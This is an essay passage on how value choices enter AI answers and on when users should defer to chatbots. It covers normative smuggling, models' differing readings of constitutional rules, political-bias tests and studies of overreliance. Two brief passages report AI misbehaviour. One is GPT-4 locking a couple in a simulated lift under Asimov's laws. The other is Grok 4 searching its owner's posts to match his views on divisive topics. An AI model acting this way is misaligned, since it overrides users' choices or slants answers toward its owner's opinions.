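This simplifies to 7*w* > 4, so A wins only if *w* is more than 4/7, or about 57%. With equal weights, B wins by 7.5 to 7, but with 60% on output, A wins by 7.4 to 7.2. No one can work out from the CVs whether output should count for 50% or 60%.

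If the model replies that A is the most qualified, the manager may think she has learned a fact about A. But she has also adopted a view of what the job needs, which may not be the one she would have chosen. If her last three hires quarrelled with their colleagues, for example, she might care most about teamwork. The model's criteria have replaced hers without the answer showing it, which is a case of what Gur-Arieh and colleagues call normative smuggling. They compare it to the word "obesity", which people treat as a plain description although it also carries moral judgements about discipline and responsibility.

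Nobody has to intend this, although "smuggling" suggests that somebody is hiding something. A model trained on many examples of people praising productive employees could favour output even if no developer thought about hiring. A human recruiter who says "A is clearly stronger" also smuggles in a value choice, and a manager who asks for the most qualified candidate without saying what she wants leaves that choice to whoever answers. But the recruiter may know the company, and the manager can learn over the years that he always prefers people with high output. If she asks a chatbot why it chose A, it will give her reasons, but they may not be what produced the answer.

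Adding a probability wouldn't help the manager, because "A is 80% likely to be the most qualified" still doesn't show her the weights. But Jeffrey's division of labour can still work if the reply gives her the two sets of scores and the point at which the answer changes. Here, she should hire A only if output matters to her at least a third more than teamwork. She might find that hard to judge, but she would know that her decision depended on it.

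In real cases, values can affect the scores too. Someone had to judge that B's output deserved a 6 and decide whether to count a year of parental leave against it. Taking a weighted average is also a choice. If the job requires at least a 6 for teamwork, A is ruled out whatever the weights.

### Rules that models read differently

Companies also build such choices into systems that apply one word to huge numbers of cases. For instance, online platforms use language models to decide which posts are hate speech, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues cite two studies that found different models use different implicit definitions of it. A model that counts only threats and incitement would allow a post telling immigrants to go home, while a model that counts any demeaning remark about a group might flag it.

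Two models could use the same definition and still disagree because one flags a post when it is 50% likely to break the rule and the other only when it is 90% likely. Outsiders can have trouble telling whether models differ in their definitions or their thresholds. Either way, a platform that switches to a newer or cheaper model could change what its users may say without anyone at the company discussing it.

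Words like "unbiased" have the same problem. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe research by Wang and colleagues in which models told to give unbiased answers tended to ignore differences between groups. Some ideas of fairness require ignoring those differences, while others require taking them into account, for example by screening people earlier when a disease is much more common in their group.

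Developers also use language models to apply rules during training. In Constitutional AI, a method introduced by Anthropic, people write a list of principles. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers using principles picked at random, and the developer trains it on the rewritten versions. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle, and these choices guide further training. The result therefore depends on how people word the principles and how a model interprets them in thousands of cases.

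*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) shows how much that second step can matter. The researchers gave GPT-4 the novelist Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm, and put it in charge of an imaginary lift during a deadly epidemic. When a couple insisted on going to the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in. The laws don't specify whether being trapped in a lift counts as harm.

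For a larger test, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the constitution of Anthropic's Claude and asked five openly available models whether the replies in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations, and for two rules, in more than 85%. One of those two required a reply to recognise a right to equality and protection against discrimination, and the other to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

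Those figures are startling, because five judges who answered yes or no by tossing coins would fail to agree 94% of the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues take the 85% as a sign that reasonable people hold different moral views about what benefits humanity. The disagreement could also have a more mundane explanation. The researchers drew the conversations at random from ordinary use, and a reply about formatting a spreadsheet doesn't indicate any desire about humanity. One model might pass such a reply because it does nothing wrong, while another might fail it because it doesn't do what the rule demands. The models would then disagree about how to treat a rule that doesn't apply, not about morality.

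The rewording may have made the models disagree more. Anthropic's principles are used to choose which of two answers is better in some respect, whereas the adapted rules state what a reply must do. It is easier to judge which of two replies shows more respect for equality than whether a single reply about spreadsheets shows enough. The experiment therefore gives strong evidence that models interpret general rules differently, but it doesn't measure how often they would disagree while training Claude.

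To make readings more consistent, He and colleagues suggest borrowing from the law. Telling all five models to follow the same interpretive strategy, such as reading a rule narrowly, generally reduced disagreement on the five most disputed rules. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object that this treats disagreement as noise. If every model gave the same reading of a contested word, they argue, the choice would still be there and would be harder to see. Both points seem right. Consistency is worth having because a rule is of little use if its meaning changes with the model that applies it. But two developers could each be perfectly consistent while one reads "harm" narrowly and the other reads it broadly, and somebody would still have to justify the reading.

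### Who makes the choices and what they publish

Developers make most of these choices, and some publish a good deal about their aims. OpenAI's Model Spec, first published in 2024, describes how its models should behave, including that they should take an objective point of view by default and not steer users towards an agenda. Anthropic's first published constitution, from 2023, was a list of short principles, some drawing on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. A much longer version in January 2026 explained the reasoning behind the company's values and included guidance for Claude to be even-handed on political topics and generally not to volunteer opinions on divisive issues.

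Anthropic has also asked the public for input, in a project described by He and colleagues. About 1,000 American adults proposed more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes on them. One proposal was that AI should accept people of all races, religions and sexual orientations, and another was that developers shouldn't train it on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. The organisers kept the statements that won enough agreement within the different opinion groups, then rephrased them for training. Voting gave the public some influence over the wording, but it couldn't determine how a model would interpret that wording.

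Publishing a rule helps outsiders criticise it and compare it with what the model does. But they generally can't see most of the training data, or the individual judgements through which training turned the rule into behaviour. Businesses that build products on a model can also add their own instructions, which their customers may never see.

Both companies published tests of political bias in late 2025. OpenAI's test used about 500 prompts on 100 topics, written with different political slants and amounts of emotion. A model then graded the replies for faults such as presenting a political opinion as the chatbot's own, covering only one side, or dismissing the user's view. OpenAI found little bias in replies to neutral questions and more in replies to emotionally charged ones. It also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT replies showed signs of political bias, a figure that is low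 partly because most conversations aren't about politics.

Anthropic tested whether AI models were even-handed by using 1,350 pairs of prompts to request the same kind of help from opposite sides, such as an essay for and an essay against a policy. Another model graded whether both replies were equally thorough and showed equal willingness to help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was even-handed on 94% of the pairs, compared with 89% for GPT-5, 96% for Grok 4 and 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models are now old, and small differences between their scores may depend on the choice of prompts and grader.

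It is worth testing whether a chatbot treats opposing sides equally, because anyone can recognise a refusal to help one side. But somebody has to decide which requests from each side are equivalent, and a chatbot that writes equally good essays for both could still favour one when a user asks it what to think.

Something like that happened with Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Soon after its release in July 2025, users and reporters found that it sometimes searched X for Musk's posts before answering questions about divisive subjects, such as the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe this as an extreme case of one platform owner gaining power over contested questions. xAI said the model had no opinion of its own, so it looked for what the company or Musk had said in order to match it. The company then changed the model's instructions.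 Users caught the problem because Grok displayed its searches. The same leaning would have been much harder to notice if it had come from training.

In the same month, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Under the neutrality principle, models should be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", and developers shouldn't deliberately build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order applies only to models the government buys, although a developer may not want to maintain a separate model for one customer. It lists diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma, but a supporter of such policies could fairly reply that this is itself a political judgement.

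### Neutrality as an aim

There is a good case for wanting chatbots to be neutral, whatever one thinks of that order. A handful of unelected companies answer questions for more than a billion people. Landes and colleagues found that advice from a chatbot can change people's moral answers, so even a slight lean could matter when so many people use the same few models. People who disagree about politics also need some sources they can share. A chatbot that keeps its own preferences out of its answers leaves users to apply their own, as Jeffrey wanted scientists to do.

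Critics reply that no such position exists. Fisher, Appel and colleagues argued in a 2025 paper that true political neutrality in AI is impossible, though they thought developers could usefully approximate it. A developer who wants a model to stay neutral on contested questions must first decide which questions those are. Abortion will count as contested and the shape of the Earth won't, but people will disagree about many questions in between. The middle position on health care or guns differs between the United States and Britain. Giving two sides equal space makes the one with less evidence look stronger than it is. Even choosing between "estate tax" and "death tax" takes a side, and refusing to discuss the subject mostly helps people who are content with the status quo.

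These points show that every answer involves some value choices, but some answers are still more partisan than others. Spectators can tell a fair referee from one who has bet on the match, even though no referee is perfectly impartial. Similarly, a chatbot that searches for its owner's opinions is further from neutral than one that sets out the main positions, even if somebody had to choose which positions those were.

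Neutrality also means different things for different questions. When the evidence favours one side, a fair answer makes clear how strongly it does, and "some experts disagree" can mislead more than a plain answer would. When people disagree about values, describing the main reasonable views is closer to neutral, and this is what Overton pluralism aims for. Neither approach settles whether the manager should hire A or B. She has to choose one, and any recommendation will favour some weighting of output against teamwork.

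For cases like hers, Rudner's conclusion is more useful than neutrality. He thought scientists should stop pretending to make no value judgements, and that objectivity lay partly in being precise about which ones they had made. Similarly, the 2025 order lets companies meet the neutrality principle partly by disclosing a model's instructions and specifications. But not many users will read a long document, and no chatbot could list every judgement behind an answer, which might go back to how somebody counted tumours in rats. It could mention the judgements that would change its recommendation if they were made differently. For example, it could tell the patient with a 3% chance of a serious condition that its advice to see a doctor assumes a missed diagnosis is far worse than a wasted morning. The patient would learn more from that than from a promise that the chatbot is unbiased.

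## When it is reasonable to let an AI answer replace your own judgement

A patient who takes heart pills asks a chatbot whether a certain cold remedy is safe to take with them. The chatbot answers yes, but he vaguely remembers reading that the remedy isn't safe. Suppose he knows that the chatbot is right about such questions more often than he is. Should his memory still count for anything?

Philosophers have argued about the same problem with human experts. Defenders of preemption think an expert's verdict should replace a layperson's own reasons, while defenders of the total-evidence view think the layperson should weigh the two together.

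### Replacing one's own reasons

Preemption comes from political philosophy, where Joseph Raz argued that a legitimate authority's orders replace the reasons people would otherwise weigh. A driver who accepts the law's authority stops at a red light without considering how late she is or how large the fine would be. Linda Zagzebski applied this idea to belief in a 2012 book, which she summarises in *Epistemic Authority and Its Critics* (2014). She argues that an authority's belief in a claim p is a reason to believe p that "replaces my other reasons relevant to believing p". The layperson still remembers her other reasons but should no longer count them.

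Zagzebski thinks people should treat someone as an authority when they conscientiously judge that they are more likely to reach the truth by believing what that person believes than by working it out themselves. According to a review of her book *Epistemic Authority* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she allows that an object can also be an authority, so her view extends easily to a chatbot.

The main argument for preemption is about track records. *Experts and Peer Disagreement* (Lackey, 2018) quotes Raz's version. Suppose a layperson who makes more mistakes than an authority makes up her own mind first, then gives the authority's answer some extra weight. Raz says she is wrong only as often as the authority when she ends up with its answer, but as often as she was before when she still sides against it. She would therefore do better to adopt the authority's answer every time.

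Zagzebski supports this by comparing people with rats. If a light flashes green 75% of the time and red otherwise, people tend to predict green about 75% of the time, so they are right on only 62.5% of flashes (0.75² + 0.25²). Rats choose green every time and are right on 75%.

Arnon Keren accepts preemption but, in *Zagzebski on Authority and Preemption in the Domain of Belief* (2014), rejects Zagzebski's attempt to justify it by analogy with politics. He argues instead that trusting a speaker means lowering one's guard, and that someone who still weighs her own reasons has not done this. His view is close to Nguyen's idea of trust as an unquestioning attitude. In *Epistemic Authority* (2022), Jäger replies that people can lower their guard without dropping it completely, and that Keren hasn't shown when it is rational to trust so fully.

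### Weighing all the evidence

Lackey thinks a person could do as well as the rats without discarding any of her own reasons, by treating the authority's word as strong enough to outweigh them every time. The track-record argument therefore supports adopting the authority's answer, but it doesn't show that her own reasons should stop counting. Lackey adds that the person could do even better by following the authority except when she knows it is wrong. That is true, but people who feel sure that an authority is wrong are often mistaken.

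The two sides disagree most sharply about absurd advice. If a trusted doctor tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour, Zagzebski allows the patient to stop treating the doctor as an authority, because he is more certain that the dose is too high than that the doctor is a good guide to his health. Lackey objects that the patient is then just weighing the doctor's word against his other evidence.

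Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* defends preemption but agrees that Zagzebski's reply fails. If a patient's medical reasons no longer count, he can't use them to dismiss the doctor, though he can still use reasons from outside medicine, such as what other doctors say. The paper also points out that an answer can seem absurd and still be true. If someone adds 12 metres to a rope tied tightly around the equator and lifts it evenly off the ground, most people expect the gap to be close to zero, but it is about 1.9 metres.

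Another objection is that authorities don't know everything. Jäger retells a story from the philosopher Józef Bocheński, who as a trainee pilot carefully planned a flight at 9,500 feet. His instructor called the plan nonsense, told him to fly at 5,500 feet by another route, and took off without explaining. Bocheński followed him. The instructor knew the route by heart, but he may never have considered the trainee's reasons, some of which may have been good.

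Lackey thinks preemption, letting an authority's judgement replace your own, is never the right response. Jäger and Katherine Dormandy accept that it can be, for instance when the layperson has no idea and the authority is known to be very reliable. Dormandy also argues that when the authority agrees with the layperson, the layperson's own reasons can add support.

### What disagreement does to confidence

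Suppose the patient and the chatbot answer 100 yes/no questions about medicines. He is right 70% of the time and it is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. On average, the results are:

| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Patient right | 63 | 7 |
| Patient wrong | 27 | 3 |

The patient and the chatbot agree on 66 of the 100 questions and are right on 63 of those, or about 95%. They disagree on the other 34, and the chatbot is right on 27 of those, or about 79%. On both the preemption view and the total-evidence view, the patient should therefore adopt the chatbot's answer every time, and he will be right on 90 questions. But on the preemption view he should be 90% confident in each answer, while on the total-evidence view he should be 95% confident when he and the chatbot agree and 79% confident when they don't.

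The patient is wrong in 79% of his disagreements with the chatbot. Raz assumed that a layperson who sides against the authority is wrong only as often as she was before, which would be 30% of the time here, so the case for deferring is stronger than he claimed.

The difference in confidence matters when the patient can check. Suppose a mistake about the cold remedy would give him a miserable night, which he considers eight times as bad as the bother of ringing a pharmacist who always knows the answer. If he lets the chatbot's answer replace his vague memory, he is 90% confident, and the expected harm of not ringing is 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 times the bother of a call, so he takes the remedy without ringing. If he also weighs his memory, he is 79% confident, and the expected harm rises to about 1.7 times the bother of a call, so he rings.

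Weighing his own opinion alongside the chatbot's can also save him effort. If a mistake were 15 times as bad as having to make a phone call, someone who was 90% confident in every answer would call to check all 100. Someone who also counted his own opinion would check only the 34 on which he and the chatbot disagreed.

Now suppose that the chatbot is right only 60% of the time on this topic, though the patient still thinks it is right 90% of the time. If he adopts all its answers, he gets 60 questions right, ten fewer than he would alone. Weighing its answers against his own doesn't prevent this by itself, because he still believes the chatbot is the better source and sides with it. But if he rings the pharmacist whenever they disagree, he makes 46 calls and gets 88 questions right. Forming his own opinion protects him even though he badly overestimates the chatbot, because he can use disagreements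 to decide when to check.

This depends on the errors being independent, which they wouldn't be if the patient's memory of the cold remedy came from an earlier conversation with the same chatbot.

### People who weigh badly

The patient in this example knows both accuracy rates and does the sums correctly. Preemptionists reply that real laypeople don't. Grundmann argues that a layperson who adds her own reasons to an expert's verdict will usually end up more or less confident than the expert, and that this difference will probably be a mistake. She may double-count evidence the expert has already considered, rely on evidence the expert knows to be irrelevant, or give good evidence the wrong weight.

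In the example, if the patient keeps his own answer in a third of the disagreements, chosen no better than at random, his score falls from 90 to about 83. Overruling the chatbot would help only if he were right in more than half of the cases he picked, and he is right in only 21% of all disagreements. Similarly, even when Zonca and colleagues' participants knew how accurate their best adviser was, they did worse than they would have by copying it.

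Grundmann's argument is strongest when the expert has already considered everything the layperson knows. If the patient's only evidence is a leaflet warning that the chatbot has taken into account, his memory of it adds little. Jäger isn't convinced that this makes it irrational to weigh one's own reasons alongside the expert's answer. He argues that learning that an authority finds a reason persuasive is different from having that reason, and may support it further.

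The preemptionist reply is a stronger objection to overruling the chatbot than to checking its answer. To decide whether to call the pharmacist, the patient needs to notice that he disagrees with the chatbot and know roughly how harmful a mistake would be. He doesn't need to work out how reliable his memory is. If his memory is poor, he will make some unnecessary calls, but he won't replace correct answers with wrong ones.

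### Lange's rule for AI

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies the debate to AI systems that are reliably better than their users in some domain. Lange thinks AI strengthens three standard objections to preemption, though he understands its appeal here, since some systems make fewer errors than human experts, don't get tired and are free of some human biases.

His first objection is that an authority may have missed something the user knows. People remember this about human experts, but they may assume that a system with an impressive record has already taken their reasons into account. This is a real danger with software that only reads a scan. With a chatbot, the patient can mention the leaflet and ask again, which Bocheński couldn't do once his instructor had taken off. If the chatbot then changes its answer, the patient needs to know whether it was because of the leaflet or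 because he sounded doubtful.

Lange's second objection builds on Lackey's worry about communities with bad authorities. Someone who grew up among white supremacists may sincerely judge that their leaders are the best guides to the truth, and preemption then gives her no way to use her own evidence against them. AI systems can also influence what people read and believe without people noticing. Lange adds that these systems don't show the hesitation or self-doubt that might warn users something is wrong. This claim is too strong for current chatbots, which often express doubt.

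The third objection is that preemption takes away a user's own reasons and may not give her others. A doctor who adopts a system's diagnosis without knowing which features of the scan mattered has stopped relying on her own medical reasoning and has only the diagnosis in its place. Chatbots usually give reasons, so this objection applies more to other kinds of AI.

Lange therefore prefers a total-evidence view, on which an AI system's output adds to the user's reasons without replacing them. He turns this into a rule. The user should withhold or reconsider deference if any of these conditions holds:

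1. The question lies outside the domain in which the system has proved reliable.
2. There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
3. A human or AI source of comparable reliability disagrees.
4. The user has reasons of his own that the system plausibly didn't consider.

The rule ends: "Otherwise, U defers".

In practice, a patient following this view would usually do the same thing as one following Grundmann's version of preemption. Grundmann also limits an expert's authority to her own field, lets laypeople take other experts' disagreement into account, and doesn't ask them to give up evidence that the expert may not have. Preemptionists can also accept that evidence of repeated errors is a reason to stop treating a source as an authority at all.

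The two views still differ over reasons that the AI has already considered. By Lange's definition these should keep some weight, but his rule doesn't use them. If the patient has only a hunch about the cold remedy, and none of the four conditions holds, he defers to the AI. The rule doesn't require him to be less confident than if he had agreed with it. Adding this requirement would make the rule a real alternative to preemption, because he would sometimes go to the pharmacist when under preemption he wouldn't.

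The rule also leaves open what users should believe when they don't defer. Suppose two chatbots, each right 90% of the time and with independent errors, give opposite answers about the remedy. Their evidence cancels out. If the patient's own opinion is also independent and right 70% of the time, he should now be 70% confident in it, even though it could not have overruled either chatbot alone.

*The Weaknesses of Weak Preemptionism* criticises qualified versions of preemption, partly because some of them can't explain how a layperson could rationally keep disagreeing with an authority. Lange's rule can explain this when the layperson has a new reason or a reliable source that supports her view. The rule doesn't let her keep disagreeing because of an old hunch, but in the medicines example she shouldn't, because the chatbot is right in most disagreements.

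Lange hopes that his view will stop doctors and other specialists from losing their skills, because they have to stay alert for exceptions. His rule requires those skills but may not preserve them. A radiologist who defers on nearly every scan gets little practice at reading scans herself, and may become worse at noticing when she shouldn't defer.

He also thinks few current systems qualify for the deference he describes. A system would need sustained accuracy in its domain, continuing checks on its reliability, and some way for users to tell when an exception applies. He considers narrow medical imaging systems the closest, if they have passed careful clinical tests and let doctors question odd results. It is harder to show that a general chatbot meets these conditions because people ask it about almost everything.

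### Questions without an answer key

A figure like 90% means that somebody compared the chatbot's answers with the correct ones. That is possible for drug interactions, but not for a choice that depends on the patient's values, such as whether to have the catheter procedure for a harmless flutter. Researchers could compare the chatbot's advice with that of a panel of cardiologists, but the score would measure only how often the two agreed.

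Grundmann's argument doesn't cover such questions either. It applies only when there is no reason to think several answers would be equally rational. He considers exceptions unusual, which seems fair for a layperson asking an astronomer about a comet. But people also ask chatbots about careers, quarrels and medical choices, so exceptions are probably more common with chatbots.

The patient can still defer on parts of the question. The chatbot may know far better than he does how often the procedure works and how often it goes wrong, and researchers can check both. He is usually the better judge of how much the flutter bothers him. Grundmann similarly argues that a doctor with a brain scan can't overrule a patient who feels terrible pain, because the patient has a better way of telling whether he is in pain. The patient with the flutter has less of an advantage in predicting how he would feel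 a year after the procedure, where earlier patients' experience may be a better guide than his own imagination.

### Moral advice and understanding

The lack of an answer key is also a problem for moral advice, even if moral questions have right answers. Lackey quotes Sarah McGrath, who argues that experts are easiest to identify when an uncontroversial check shows who gets things right, and that moral expertise has no such check. Without one, nobody can establish the track record that the argument for preemption depends on.

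Zagzebski nevertheless defends moral authority. She thinks that thoughtful people can recognise wisdom even in someone from a very different time, and gives Jesus, Socrates and the Buddha as examples. She also offers a test that doesn't require knowing the right answers. People may treat someone as an authority if they judge that beliefs they take from that person are more likely to survive their own careful reflection than beliefs they reach alone. Lackey replies that racist beliefs can also survive reflection by someone shaped by a racist community. AI could weaken the test in a similar way. If someone takes moral advice from a chatbot and then uses the same chatbot to reflect on it, the advice's survival is weak evidence that it was good.

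Moral deference can still make sense when people know their own weaknesses. Lackey imagines that she is bad at recognising sexism but has a colleague who is excellent at it. If she weighed her colleague's word against her own impressions, she would let the faulty impressions back in. Lackey also quotes Paulina Sliwa, who argues that someone worried about her own bias can't rely on further thought to remove it, because she may talk herself out of good advice. For Sliwa, moral advice is useful because it can "put an end to one's reflections".

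People whose self-interest may bias their judgement could defer to a chatbot. Suppose a man is dividing his late mother's belongings with his sister and suspects that he is being greedy. The chatbot gains nothing from the division, so its answer may be fairer than his even if it has no special moral knowledge. But it has only his account. If he leaves out that his sister cared for their mother for three years, the chatbot may approve a division that is unfair to her.

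Jäger argues that people want understanding from an authority as well as true beliefs, and that preemption makes this harder to gain. To understand a question, a person has to see how the reasons for and against an answer fit together, which is difficult if he has set his own reasons aside. In *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015), Jäger called Zagzebski's approach "Hobbesian", after Thomas Hobbes, who defended nearly absolute political authority. His alternative is a "Socratic" authority, who may not know the answer but helps people find new reasons and give their old ones the right weight. Good teachers often work like this because they want pupils to see where they went wrong, not just copy the correction.

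Lackey uses a medical example to show what is missing when someone knows a fact without understanding it. Matilda, an experienced cancer doctor, is away when a patient's test results arrive. A colleague she trusts tells her only that the diagnosis is pancreatic cancer, and she states this to the patient as fact. She may well know that it is true, but she can't answer his questions about it. Lackey concludes that an expert must be able to explain and defend what she asserts. A doctor who repeated an AI system's diagnosis without seeing the reasons for it would be in the same position.

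The brother has a similar problem if he gives his sister a larger share only because the chatbot told him to. He has probably done the right thing, but he can't explain to her why it was fair, and he may not recognise the same issue when they have to sell the house. He could ask the chatbot for the strongest case on each side and try to answer each one himself, though a clear reply from the chatbot might make him think he understands more than he does.

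But understanding isn't always worth waiting for. If he was about to cheat his sister, it matters more to her that he stops than that he can explain why, and he can work out the reasons after she has her share.

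## What helps users keep doubting where they should

Under Lange's rule, a user should stop deferring to an AI system when he has some sign that it has made a mistake. Often he has none, because wrong answers can be as clear and well argued as right ones. Developers could print a warning under every reply, but a patient who came to distrust everything a chatbot told him would lose the benefit of its good advice.

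### Good doubt and general suspicion

An AI system's answer can be right or wrong, and a user can accept or reject it:

| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| AI is right | Good reliance | Underuse |
| AI is wrong | Overreliance | Good doubt |

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) uses the term "appropriate reliance" for following the AI when it is right and one's own judgment when the AI is wrong. A remedy promotes appropriate reliance if people accept fewer wrong answers without accepting fewer right ones. If they accept fewer of both, they may only have become more suspicious of the AI, and whether that helps depends on how often the AI is right.

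Suppose a remedy lowers acceptance of wrong answers by *w* percentage points and acceptance of right answers by *r* points. Suppose also that each question has two possible answers, so anyone who rejects the AI's answer gives the other one. If the AI is right with probability *a*, the remedy makes people more accurate only when:

(1 − *a*) × *w* > *a* × *r*

If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, encouraging users to doubt it reduces their errors only if the share of wrong answers this leads them to reject (*w*) is more than nine times the share of right answers it leads them to reject (*r*). The required ratio is lower if accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, or if people who doubt an answer check it before deciding.

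When Shaw and Nave combined payment with feedback, people rejected more wrong answers and followed slightly more right ones. But a chatbot usually can't show users afterwards which of its answers were right, so researchers have also tried changing the answers.

### Wording that expresses doubt

A chatbot can say how sure it is, but everyday words for probability are imprecise. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people used and understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. People also took the word to mean a higher chance when the stakes were higher, as when it described deafness rather than insomnia, even if the two were equally common. A percentage avoids some of this confusion but can suggest more precision than the model has.

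Clear wording also has to appear on the right answers. Steyvers and colleagues found that people judged answers better when the wording followed the model's own probability. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, show what can happen when that signal is poor. In their puzzle, a person describes pieces to an AI system, which has to pick them out from 24 similar ones. The 210 participants read recorded exchanges from the person's side and chose whether to accept each of GPT-4.1's moves, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a clearer instruction. GPT-4.1 had picked the right piece only 36% of the time. Each group saw a different version:

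| What participants saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges on wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

Hedges worked well when the researchers, who knew the answers, added them to about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones, which no chatbot can do. When hedges were placed using GPT-4.1's own estimate of its uncertainty, participants' acceptance of right moves was 18 points lower than with the description alone, while their acceptance of wrong moves was only 7 points lower. On these moves, the estimate was no better than chance at separating right from wrong. People do respond to hedges, but a model whose uncertainty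 estimate can't separate right answers from wrong ones will put hedges on right answers as well as wrong ones.

Participants didn't need such knowledge to spot mistakes with the plain description, because they could compare it with the instruction. Similarly, a chatbot could tell the patient that it is taking "safe" to mean that few people have complications, and he could object if he meant something else. This wouldn't help him spot a false complication rate, because he doesn't know the true one.

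More detailed displays of uncertainty have so far done little to improve users' accuracy. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, 192 people answered eight hard medical questions with an AI that got half of them wrong. Colouring the words with the highest model uncertainty made people agree with the AI more. A diagram showing the uncertainty of each reasoning step led them to check less elsewhere, perhaps because reading it felt like checking. None of the displays reliably made people more accurate. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that explaining an AI's uncertainty did not change how confident people were in their decisions.

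Small differences in how an AI expresses uncertainty may matter. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* reports that, in an earlier experiment, "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did.

### Sources and contradictions

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested whether links to sources help. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with an answer from a fictional AI called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

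| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

In the first row, people accepted more wrong answers than right ones because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong. The differences between rows are more informative. Explanations made people accept more answers of both kinds. Adding sources to an explanation lowered acceptance of wrong answers but not of right ones.

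Users who saw sources without an explanation caught the most AI mistakes but also rejected some right answers. Each question had two possible answers, so by the condition above, removing the explanation and keeping the sources would improve accuracy only if the AI was right less than about 57% of the time. Most people would therefore do better with both the explanation and the sources.

Participants could also write a further question for Theta, which gives a fairly direct measure of whether an answer ended their inquiry. They did so in 65% of responses to bare wrong answers, but in only 28% when the answer came with an explanation, whether it was right or wrong. When the answer also had sources, they asked a further question after 26% of wrong answers and 13% of right ones, so their remaining questions were somewhat better targeted at wrong answers.

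Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and 45 opened at least one every time they could. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source got the answer right 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Some of that gap may exist because careful people open more sources. In a smaller study where people thought aloud in front of a researcher, they opened sources 64% of the time, compared with 26% in the larger study.

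Making answers easier to check probably helps users doubt them where they should. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them was easier than solving the task alone. A link can make checking easier, but it helps only if the source is good. Theta's sources were real and mostly accurate. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which citations increased trust even when they only weakly supported the answer. Liao and Sundar's checking button reduced trust in false health advice, but they didn't test it on true advice.

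Kim and colleagues also noticed that three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. According to one, more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but it also gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People accepted 70% of the answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83% of the other wrong answers. The researchers hadn't planned the contradictions, and those three questions may have been easier for other reasons. They suggest that software could highlight contradictions for users, but they did not test this, and it would not catch a mistake that is consistent with the rest of the explanation.

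### Several answers or a question back

A chatbot could also answer a question several times and show where its answers differ. Kim and colleagues cite earlier findings that such differences can help reduce overreliance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chatbot's first answer is right 90% of the time, and that three attempts all agree on 80% of the questions it first got right and 40% of those it first got wrong. If the attempts differ, the chance that the first answer was wrong rises from 10% to 25%. That is a good reason to check, but someone who rejected the first answer whenever the attempts differed would throw out three right answers for every wrong one.

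Agreement would lower the chance of error to about 5%, though less if the model tends to repeat its mistakes.

Users also need to see the alternatives when a question has several defensible answers, as in Overton pluralism. The two-by-two table doesn't apply here because there may be no wrong answer to reject. The alternatives should instead help users see that the question is open and still choose an option that suits them.

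Sometimes the chatbot could ask the user a question instead. If a patient asks whether a cold remedy is safe with his heart pills, the answer may depend on which pills he takes. Users in Bean and colleagues' medical experiment often left out important details. A well-chosen question requires a reply from the user but doesn't make him reject a right answer.

Models rarely asked questions in Poelitz and colleagues' puzzle. GPT-4.1 asked one after 3.5% of instructions, GPT-5.5 after 6.2% and GPT-5 after 16.7%. GPT-5's questions were partly well placed, since it asked them roughly twice as often on turns where the AI in the original recording had picked the wrong piece.

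The models' reported uncertainty rose a lot when the researchers made an instruction vaguer. When the researchers instead added similar-looking pieces, so that a clearly worded instruction could fit several of them, errors rose from 19% to 50% but reported uncertainty hardly changed. A patient who writes "my blood pressure tablet" might cause the same problem, because the phrase sounds specific but covers many drugs. Poelitz and colleagues measured how often the models produced questions, but did not test whether answering them led to better moves.

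### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

People who commit to an answer before they see the AI's can at least notice when the two differ. Researchers call designs that require this, or otherwise interrupt automatic acceptance, "cognitive forcing". Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested such designs in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), before chatbots were common. *AI Watchdog* reports that they reduced overreliance more dependably than explanations did. But it cites a later experiment in which 373 people judged the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, and three forcing methods failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations. They worked least well for people who don't enjoy thinking hard.

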